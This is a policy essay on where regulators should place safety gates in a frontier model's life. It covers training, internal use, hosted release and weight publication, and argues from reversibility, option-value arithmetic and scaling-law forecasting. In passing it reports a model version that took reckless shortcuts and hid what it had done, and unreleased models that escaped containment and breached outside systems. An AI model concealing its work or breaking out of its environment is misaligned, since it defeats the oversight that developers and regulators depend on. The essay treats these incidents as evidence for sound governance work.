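# When AI developers should have to show safety: before training, internal use, release or publication of weights

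## The steps in a model's life and the kinds of permission

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Building one takes a company many months, and a law that requires the company to show that the model is safe must specify when. That point could come before training starts, partway through training, before the company's own staff use the model, before customers can use it, or before the company publishes it for anyone to download. A gate is a point that a developer may not pass until it has met a stated safety requirement.

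### From computing time to public release

Developing a model starts with getting computing power. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) treats acquiring hardware as a separate stage and notes that many developers rent chips from companies such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so developers decide well ahead how much computation to use. They measure the size of the training run, the computation that sets the model's weights, in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it.

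The FLOP count is useful to regulators because developers can estimate it before they train the model. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies, and the European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate their total FLOP before the large training run begins.

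In pre-training, the first step, the model's weights start out random, and software adjusts them as the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Along the way, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which testers can run much like a finished model.

Post-training then turns the raw model into something people can use. It includes further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good attempts. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A rule that counted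 only pre-training would therefore miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

The most important tests for a gate are capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a secured network. A developer can use the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a step is acceptably safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that the builders and operators of nuclear power plants already have to write safety cases.

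The next step is internal use, in which the developer uses its own model for real work, such as writing the company's code, before the public can reach it. External release gives outside users access through a service the developer controls, often a few chosen organisations first and everybody else later. Weight release means publishing the weights for anyone to download, which ends the developer's control. Restricted sharing of weights can also end it. Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues recount in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023).

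The word "deployment" needs care when drafting a gate because its meaning varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for both internal and external use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) ties deployment decisions to the release of models, applications or services, which seems to exclude internal use. Two people could therefore agree on a rule that applies "before deployment" while thinking of dates weeks or months apart.

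### Where the steps overlap

Companies don't always follow the steps above so neatly. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's published account of a model's testing) gives dates for one case. The model showed signs of very strong capabilities early in training, so staff tested the first usable version for 24 hours before allowing its use in the company's internal coding agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). Anthropic had not done this with earlier models. The version passed, and internal use began on February 24.

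A few dozen significant incidents followed. Earlier versions of the model took reckless shortcuts on tasks and sometimes tried to obscure what they had done, and Anthropic changed the training at several points in response. So employees were using the model for real work for some weeks while engineers were still training it. Anthropic provided the final version only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

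A model in development can also reach systems outside the company. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models got out of a controlled environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. A requirement to show safety only before external release would have come too late to prevent the break-in, because it happened before the models were released.

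The pause also delayed some of GPT-6 Astra's training, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. By the time Astra came out on September 3, OpenAI had added its own required check before internal use, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as a "blocking alignment evaluation process". Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and that paying customers would get it within days.

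Training can continue after release. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies to Astra and to every later release in the model's lifecycle. The European Commission likewise considers a model's life to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, and counts any later changes by the same developer, before or after the model reaches the market, as part of the same model.

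### Notification, approval, standing duties and powers to stop

Besides naming the step, a rule has to specify what the developer must do at that step and who has to convince whom.

Notification requires a developer to tell an authority about a step, but not to wait for its consent. The developer must report accurately but does not have to show that the model is safe. Under the AI Act, a developer that knows its model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP must tell the Commission within two weeks and give the estimate and the method behind it. Training can continue in the meantime. An official who objects to something in the notice needs a separate power to act, and grounds for using it.

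Approval is consent that an authority must give before the developer may take the step. The developer carries the burden of proof, so thin evidence leads to refusal. If the authority does nothing, the developer must wait, although a statute could treat silence after a deadline as consent, which would make approval work more like notification with a delay. For training, Belfield says that the run should not go ahead if regulators cannot be assured that the risks are low enough.

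A standing duty applies all the time. The Commission reads the AI Act as imposing one on developers of the most capable models, who must assess and reduce serious risks continuously, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. The developer decides for itself whether to proceed. If its work was poor, the authority has to show that, usually after the developer has gone ahead.

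Under a power to stop, the developer may carry on until the authority orders a halt. The authority has to notice the problem and justify the order, probably in a hurry and with less information than the developer has. OpenAI itself chose to pause for two weeks in 2026, whereas a power to stop would let somebody outside the company impose a pause.

Real laws mix these kinds of permission. The AI Act combines notification with a presumption that any model above the threshold matches the most advanced models in capability. A developer that disagrees must provide evidence, and its obligations continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the category. The developer therefore bears a burden of proof only about the model's classification, and does not have to prove the model safe before proceeding. One kind of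 permission can also develop into another. Belfield sketches a path on which companies at first only notify the government of large training runs, later have to submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need approval.

### One model under two rules

Heron is an invented model. Its developer rents a data centre in January, pre-trains the model from March to June with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and starts post-training in July. In August, employees start using a checkpoint, and testers discover that Heron can break into well-defended networks, which nobody had predicted. Forty client companies get access in October and the general public in November.

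Suppose the law requires approval before any training run above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer applies in February. It can offer results from smaller models, a forecast, a plan for protecting the weights and a schedule of tests, but no results from Heron itself. If the authority refuses, Heron is never trained, so it can't be stolen or get loose in the company's network. If the authority approves, the discovery in August comes half a year after the decision. The law then gives the authority no way to respond unless the approval carried conditions, such as a duty to report such a finding and halt.

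Now suppose the law requires approval before outsiders get access. The developer applies in September and includes the August results. The authority can judge the actual model, and it can demand stronger safeguards or refuse. By then, though, the weights have been on the company's servers since June, and employees have been running Heron on company systems for weeks. A refusal keeps customers from using Heron but doesn't change the employees' access.

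Small changes to the story can change which rules apply. If the developer plans for 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a long stretch of reinforcement learning takes the total past 5 × 10²⁵, a training rule based only on the plan would not cover Heron. The Commission addresses this problem by making developers count compute throughout the model's life. If the developer keeps Heron to itself and sells only what Heron produces, the release rule never applies. And if the release rule covers only access for the general public, the forty clients get the model without any approval. Mythos Preview, with its small circle of partners, might also have been exempt under such a rule.

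Suppose the authority approved Heron's release because the developer filters requests, watches for misuse and can withdraw the service. If the developer later publishes the weights, those safeguards won't cover the copies other people run, so the earlier approval is of little use in judging whether publication is safe. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) therefore treats training, weight release and access through a programming interface as three separate steps at which to require permission.

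### Licences to develop and licences to deploy

The proposal to require separate licences to develop and deploy a model dates from 2023. Anderljung and colleagues, 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, began with a licence to deploy. They compared it to the rules for drugs, which companies may sell only after proper testing. But they doubted that it would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm. Someone could steal or leak a model before its release. Developers already used models internally and tried them out on a small scale, which blurred the line between developing and deploying. And developers might never release some models widely, instead using them to create intellectual property that they would distribute by other means. The group therefore suggested that a licence to develop could complement the licence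 to deploy, much as some industries need one permit to build a plant and another to run it. The licence to develop might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run.

They cautioned, however, that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had also proposed a framework that included licences for advanced models. In January 2024, Smith described three ways a government could arrange licensing. It could issue one licence before development begins, with conditions that run through to release. It could license each stage separately: Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. Or it could require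 a licence only at release and refuse it to anyone who had trained the model carelessly. This last design gives developers a reason to take care during training, even though the government checks only at release. But it does nothing about a developer that never applies, and it cannot recover weights stolen during training.

People still disagree about how to weigh an early requirement to show safety against a late one. An early requirement can prevent more harm, because theft, accidents in testing and damage during internal use all come after it, but the authority has to rely on forecasts. If the requirement comes later, the authority can base its decision on tests of the real model, though some of the harm may already have happened by then.

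Part of the disagreement is about how early a model's dangers can be predicted. Belfield accepts compute as a proxy for danger because people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. That is also a reason to wait before requiring developers to show safety. But late tests are unreliable too, since Smith notes that leading developers find new capabilities and safety problems in models they have already released. The case of Mythos Preview doesn't fully support either side. Early signs in training were informative enough to prompt a special review, but the review missed the most concerning behaviour, which was discovered only once employees were using the model.

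Anderljung and colleagues worried that regulation might hold back safety research and strengthen the companies already in the lead. Mistakes are also harder to learn from when developers need permission before training, because a model that was wrongly refused is never built and so can't show that the refusal was a mistake. If an authority wrongly approves a model, the harm it causes may eventually reveal the error.

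## Ranking the steps by how hard they are to undo

An authority with limited staff can't be equally strict at every step. Under the reversibility principle, it sets the strictest requirement before the step that is hardest to undo. The harm from a wrong decision continues until somebody notices and reverses the step, and if the step is irreversible, the harm continues even after better evidence arrives. The principle offers a way to resolve the disagreement over whether requirements should come early or late, because it bases their timing on what people could lose for good.

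### The value of deciding later

Economists worked out the reasoning for choices about land, such as whether to build on a wild valley (Arrow and Fisher, 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*; Henry, 1974, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*). Building this year settles the matter for next year too, whereas an owner who waits can still do either and may by then know more about what the wild valley is worth. An analyst who compares only the average returns of building and preserving overlooks this advantage of waiting, and so leans towards building.

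Option value is the expected gain from choosing after the uncertainty has cleared up instead of before. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for it. Let B(1) be the future benefit of building, B(0) the future benefit of leaving the land alone, and E the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Then:

option value = E[max(B(0), B(1))] − max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)])

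The first term is the expected payoff for an owner who learns the truth before choosing a course, and the second is the expected payoff for one who commits beforehand to whichever course looks better on average. The first owner can always make the same choice as the second, so option value is never negative.

Fisher points out that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still change the decision. A gate therefore needs a test that could come out either way and an authority prepared to act on the result.

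A positive option value also doesn't settle whether to wait. Arrow and Fisher accepted that an irreversible action can be the right one. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) treats option value as a correction for analysts who replace unknowns with averages. Even after that correction, the benefits of going ahead can still outweigh those of waiting. The argument for waiting is most reliable when the choice is all or nothing, as with publishing weights. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* extends it to many other choices but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

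### A release worth 10

Suppose a release is worth 10 if the model is safe and nothing if it is dangerous, and the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. The developer can wait for a decisive test, but the delay and effort would subtract 2 from the total value.

Suppose nobody can undo the release and a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm. Releasing now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5, because the developer never releases the dangerous model. The option value is 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, well above the 2 units lost to testing.

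Now suppose the developer can recall the model, which limits the loss to 5. Releasing now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25, and waiting is still worth 7.5. The test is just as good and the model is just as likely to be dangerous, but the option value has dropped to 0.25, so the developer should release now.

With these numbers, waiting for a decisive test is better if a dangerous release would do more than 40 units of harm. The value of being able to withdraw a service therefore depends on how quickly the developer does it. If a dangerous service did 5 units of harm a week, and the developer took more than eight weeks to notice and withdraw it, waiting would have been better.

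Real tests miss some dangerous models and fail some safe ones. Here is the same release with weaker tests, each still costing 2:

| Choice | Value if danger costs 100 | Value if recall limits the loss to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 4.5 | 9.25 |
| Wait for a decisive test | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Wait for a test that catches 80% of dangerous models | 6.5 | 7.45 |
| Wait for a test that catches 80% but also fails 10% of safe models | 5.55 | 6.5 |
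| Wait for a test that catches 50% and fails 10% of safe models | 4.05 | 6.43 |

Before an irreversible release, even a mediocre test is worth having. A test that never fails a safe model justifies the delay if it catches at least 40% of the dangerous ones. The test in the bottom row is so poor that releasing immediately is better than waiting for it. But if the harm from a dangerous release exceeded 190, releasing without a test would be worse than never releasing, and an authority with no useful test should refuse to allow the release.

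This arithmetic is of limited use because nobody knows the true values of the 5% and the 100 for a frontier model. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests, which found that option value favoured more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. For AI too, the size of the permanent loss probably matters more than fine adjustments to the formula.

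### Harms that only use reveals

The argument so far assumes that the developer learns by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish this from cases where the developer can learn only by acting. For example, a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the land.

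Testers can find out before release whether a model can break into a secured network, but not whether it will replace workers. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, an article in Economic Policy, gives replacing workers as an example of a harm that is hard to assess without real use. The article summarises work by the economist Joshua Gans. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, he finds that if society learns about harms only through use, faster adoption is generally better, and more so if society can reverse it.

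Because of its condition about reversal, this argument supports putting gates in the right order rather than removing them. A developer can act on what people learn from a hosted service by changing or withdrawing it, but what they learn from published weights may come too late. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, makes a related case for small pilots, because they let a company learn at limited cost and keep its later choice open. A few months of limited hosted access could likewise supply evidence for a decision about publishing the weights, although the developer's safeguards would be in place during the trial and not after publication.

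### What a developer can take back

The table orders the steps from the easiest to undo to the hardest. It assumes that nobody steals the weights along the way.

| Step | What the developer can take back | What it can't take back |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights, by deleting them | Money spent, and what the staff learned |
| Internal use | Access for employees and agents | Damage to systems inside or outside the company |
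| External release | Access for all users | Harm already done, and users' dependence |
| Weight release | Its own download page | The copies |

A developer can quickly withdraw a model it hosts. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it cut off everybody. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests, and users regained access to Fable on July 1. If Anthropic had published the weights, nobody could have cut off the people who had already downloaded them or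 made them install the new filter.

The withdrawal was still expensive. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that some customers may have built the model into internal tools and autonomous agents. The model had been available for only three days. Companies that had relied on a model for a year would lose much more, and officials would probably hesitate longer before ordering a recall.

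The episode is also weak evidence about recovering from actual harm, since Anthropic knew of no harm from the bypass. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, recounts a drug recall that came too late to prevent deaths. In 1937, an American company sold a medicine that contained a deadly ingredient of antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered every remaining gallon, but more than 100 people had already died. The agency had no power to demand evidence of safety before the sale began. Congress gave it that power the following year.

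Research insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train, don't fit neatly into the ranking because they can arise at any step. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that such improvements halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but insights are also in documents, chat messages and people's heads. The paper identifies 44 ways they can get out, including conference talks and casual conversation.

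An insight that has spread is about as hard to recall as a published model. But it does not leave the company at a single moment, so there is no obvious point at which to require a safety check, except before deliberate publication. A standing duty to limit who knows what is more realistic. Its drawbacks could include government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect at the highest levels of protection.

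### Theft during training

The ranking supports being most lenient about training, because a developer that dislikes the result can delete it, but only until the run has produced something worth stealing. RAND, an American research organisation, warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that anyone who takes the weights gains an almost unrestrained ability to abuse them. SecurityWeek's coverage of RAND's work pointed out that a thief can copy the file and leave the original untouched, so the owner may never notice. A developer could then delete a dangerous model and wrongly believe that it was gone.

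Company networks don't offer much reassurance. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they also breached OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Theft is as irreversible as publication, but an authority can't prevent it by refusing permission, so the authority's last chance to insist on protection is before the developer makes the weights. In the invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance of theft and a stolen dangerous model does as much harm as a published one. Training then carries an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5. That is a tenth of the expected loss from publishing the weights untested, but twice the 0.25 from a release that the developer can recall. The comparison is rough because a thief keeps the model from everybody else, which could reduce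 the harm, but may also have chosen it because it is dangerous.

So the reversibility principle supports an early gate, but mainly for security. *Certified Safe* would have a regulator verify security measures before authorising a large training run. A developer can demonstrate these measures in advance, but it can only forecast the model's capabilities. Good security also takes time to build. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built facilities for protecting trained models against the most advanced states, and no company could build one within a week of discovering that a checkpoint was unexpectedly dangerous.

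It is hard to decide how much security to demand, because protection against a major state costs far more than protection against criminals, and the right level depends on capabilities that nobody has yet measured. An authority could require the stronger protection for every training run above a compute threshold, even though this would overprotect some harmless models. Or it could let training begin under weaker protection and require a halt if a checkpoint crosses a set capability level, but someone might copy the weights before the halt.

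### When delay is irreversible too

Waiting can also close off options. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions, but also can't prevent the warming that happens while they wait for better science. In AI, the usual worry is that a careful developer or country will lose its lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped improving its models, the rival would need about a year to catch up.

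The calculation should count this as a loss from waiting. In the invented example, waiting for a decisive test before an irreversible release is worthwhile as long as that loss is less than 5. If the loss is 6 because a rival gains a permanent lead, the developer should release now, despite the danger. If a rival is about to publish a model with the same dangers anyway, the developer's caution prevents little harm, so the test is worth less. For this reason, a gate is weaker if it covers only some of the companies able to take the same step.

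The objection that safety gates let rivals catch up applies mostly to gates before training. While an authority considers whether a developer may publish its weights, the developer can keep using the model, selling access to it and training the next one. Publication would help rivals, who could download the model. Waiting most hurts outside researchers and companies that want to run the model themselves, and many of them can still benefit if it is released later. The objection is therefore weakest for publication, the step that needs the strictest gate under the reversibility principle.

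It is harder to say whether a delay before training adds enough safety. Gan models a developer that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling without falling more than a year behind schedule. In the main scenario, safety research has to reduce the danger of the final AI model 57-fold. That takes at least 17.2 of the 30 available months, even with all computing power devoted to it. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule could satisfy both limits. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan's model does show, however, that a delay helps only if someone uses the time to learn or to build protection. It also gives a reason not to pause too late, since a pause can't repair harm that has already happened.

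### How one step leads to the next

A reversible step can make an irreversible one more likely. A company that has trained a model wants to earn back the money it spent, and one with customers for a hosted version may face pressure to publish the weights. In the example, suppose a recallable release might lead the developer to publish the weights without a test, which would raise the loss from 5 to 100 if the model is dangerous. Once the chance that the release leads to untested publication passes about 37%, waiting before the first release becomes the better choice.

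Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) note in *Technology Speed Limits* that, as a technology spreads, a regulator may also lose the incentive to follow through on a policy it has announced. They study a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology at each date, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. They prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, and that it is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace. Their proof assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down, which is true of published weights but only partly true of a hosted service.

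The authority can answer this objection by counting the later risk when it judges the earlier step, and then reducing that risk. Requiring a separate safety test before weight release would achieve most of the reduction, because developers would then be unlikely to publish weights untested. The authority should set the conditions for passing that test before it approves the hosted release, while few customers depend on the model and a refusal would still cause little disruption.

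## Before a large training run: what a developer can show

Nobody can test a model when its developer applies to train it, because the model does not exist yet. The value of a gate before training therefore depends, in this case, on how much of the August discovery about Heron's hacking the developer could have predicted in February, and on what the developer could prove without predictions.

### What a scaling law predicts

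Developers already forecast their models, because a large run is too expensive to start blindly. Their main tool is the scaling law, a formula that they fit to the results of small training runs and then extend to a large one. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues gave a widely used version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, averaged over a large sample. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. E is the loss that remains however large the model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to divide it between a bigger model and more data.

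*Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the values that Hoffmann's group found: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Suppose Heron has 250 billion weights and trains on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.054 + 0.064, or about 1.81. A model with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the data would need a hundredth of the compute and have a predicted loss of 1.93. At these losses, the smaller model would typically give the correct next token a probability of 14.5%, and Heron would give it 16.4%. A real developer would fit its own values, because these come from 2022 models.

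Forecasts of loss can be very accurate. For example, OpenAI used smaller models to predict GPT-4's final loss closely, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so luck on individual ones cancels out.

But the step from 14.5% to 16.4% doesn't show whether Heron can break into a network. Hacking makes up a tiny share of the text, so a model could get much better at it without visibly changing the average. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, provided they train on the same data. Testers could therefore examine an existing model with the same loss and training data as Heron, if there were one. But a developer usually builds a frontier model to reach a lower loss than any of its earlier models, so it usually has no such model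 to test.

OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's programming ability. Before training ended, it recorded forecasts of the model's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that it had sorted into six groups by difficulty. Most of the forecasts were accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method needs a measurable success rate from several smaller models, and if those models almost never succeed, there is no trend to extend. This limitation is especially serious for a safety rule, because the most worrying abilities are the ones that no earlier model had.

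### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed, and called such abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump can come from how researchers score the task.

Steady improvement in a model's skill can look like a sudden jump in its score if a task takes ten steps and the model gets credit only when all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes the task in 0.6% of attempts. At 80% per step it completes the task in 11% of attempts, and at 95% in 60%.

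Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, note that scoring a test differently sometimes removes an apparent jump in ability, but that some abilities still improve abruptly. Schaeffer's group calls for tests whose results are easier to predict in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024).

An authority can use the idea by asking developers to measure the separate steps of a dangerous task in their small models. But the idea offers limited reassurance, because harm can still jump suddenly even if the jump in skill is an artefact of scoring. An intruder may get no data until they complete the last of the ten steps of a break-in.

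### How large the errors are

Forecasts work much better for some tasks than for others. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell again, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Trends on the same task can also differ between laboratories. Scores on one test of common sense improved steadily in one study and erratically in another. An authority therefore can't assume that one company's trend will hold for the next applicant.

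Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple were more successful in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They ran 130 experiments and predicted test scores directly from compute, without first predicting the loss. They fitted the formula −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is the score and C the compute, to their smaller runs, then used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Their predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points across 12 tests, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

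These errors are small, but the group fitted its formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so the formula has the same gap as OpenAI's method. The forecast also covers only a short range of compute. To forecast Heron over a factor of 6.7 in compute, the developer would first need a test model of about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is nearly large enough to cross the EU's threshold.

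In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how good a model can get with a given amount of pre-training. They used about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate a ceiling for each level of compute, meaning a score that 98% of models stay under. When they checked the ceilings against later models, the share under the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of 98% on four of six tests. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the ceiling with no more pre-training than before. The main comparison was deliberately limited to levels of compute already observed, so it is weak evidence about a run larger than any before it. Neither this study nor Apple's included a hacking test.

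Forecasts from very small models need particular care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on one of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they found no scaling law. They needed 256 to find an accurate one, and even then small errors grew as they extended the curve to larger models. An authority that receives such a forecast should ask how many combinations of settings the developer tried at each size.

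A developer's forecast would probably be less accurate if it used data from other companies. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports predicting the performance of each of four companies' models from the trends of the other three, with an average error of 9.2%, ranging from 6.5% for OpenAI to 12.4% for Anthropic. Forecasts improve once the run is under way, which is one reason to test checkpoints during the run as well. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports extending trends from early checkpoints to about four times the compute in pre-training. In post-training, the trends were extended to nearly twice the compute, with an average error of 3.8% of the indicator's range.

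### Two recent checks on foresight

Laboratory studies measure how well a formula extends a curve. People who had to forecast AI progress in advance were less accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

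A good forecasting record doesn't guarantee much either. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. A year later, scores on the same test were far above the forecasts. The 2025 forecasters were also 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test that is more relevant to a safety authority.

These forecasters were predicting the progress of a whole industry by a certain date. A developer forecasting its own model knows the compute, the data and the results of its small runs, so its forecasts should be more accurate. Todd's scoring is consistent with this, since company leaders came close and were only slightly too optimistic. But a company talking to investors wants to sound optimistic, while one applying for permission to train has a reason to predict a harmless model. The authority would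 need to compare the company's forecasts with the outcomes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, checked hacking ability specifically. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to compromise it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

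The test was easier for the models in some ways, because AISI had switched off their safeguards and a misconfiguration gave them extra access at the start. Still, the people who misjudged the speed of progress test these models for a living. OpenAI had announced in August that it was delaying Astra's release because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). An approval given before training would have been out of date by then.

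Sol's results made Astra's break-in partly predictable. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, found small differences between the two models on many tests of single skills. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks to Sol's 94%, 100% to 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% to 51% on evasion. Such small gains could have led to a break-in because they compound over many steps. If an attack takes 20 steps, raising the success rate per step from 85% to 99% raises the chance of completing it from 4% to 82%. So when a model does well on the separate skills but fails at the whole attack, an authority should assume that the next model may succeed.

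Irregular also concluded that Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas AISI watched it defeat a hardened network. The targets differed, so both findings may be right. But if two evaluators can reach such different conclusions about a finished model, nobody should expect a precise assessment of an unfinished one.

### What a developer can submit

Much of the evidence an authority needs doesn't depend on predicting what the model will be able to do. Security is the best example. In February inspectors can examine the servers that will hold Heron's weights, count the people with access and hire a team to try to break in. Belfield noted in 2024 that no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates and its own disloyal employees. An authority can check whether a developer has reached that level before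 training starts.

The developer can also forecast the model's abilities, with an error range based on its earlier forecasts. Suppose it predicts that Heron will solve 35% of the tasks in a hacking test, and its earlier predictions missed by up to 20 points, so the range is 15% to 55%. If the authority considers a model dangerous at 50%, which falls within that range, the developer should have protection suited to a dangerous model in place from the first day, even though its best guess is only 35%.

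A testing plan specifies the tests, when they will happen, who will run them, and how much time and computing power the testers will get. Halting conditions specify the result that stops the run, the person who can stop it, and what happens to the weights afterwards. Containment means the barriers that keep a model from reaching other systems while it trains or takes tests. OpenAI's breakout of July 2026 is a reason to ask for containment before training.

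*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight things that companies could disclose before a run. The list includes most of the above, plus the planned dates, the expected FLOP, a description of the data, and the location and ownership of the computing cluster. Officials can compare these details with the developer's predictions and ask, for example, why an enormous run on a huge dataset is expected to produce only modest abilities. The data also matter on their own, since a model trained on biological sequences may become more useful for making weapons.

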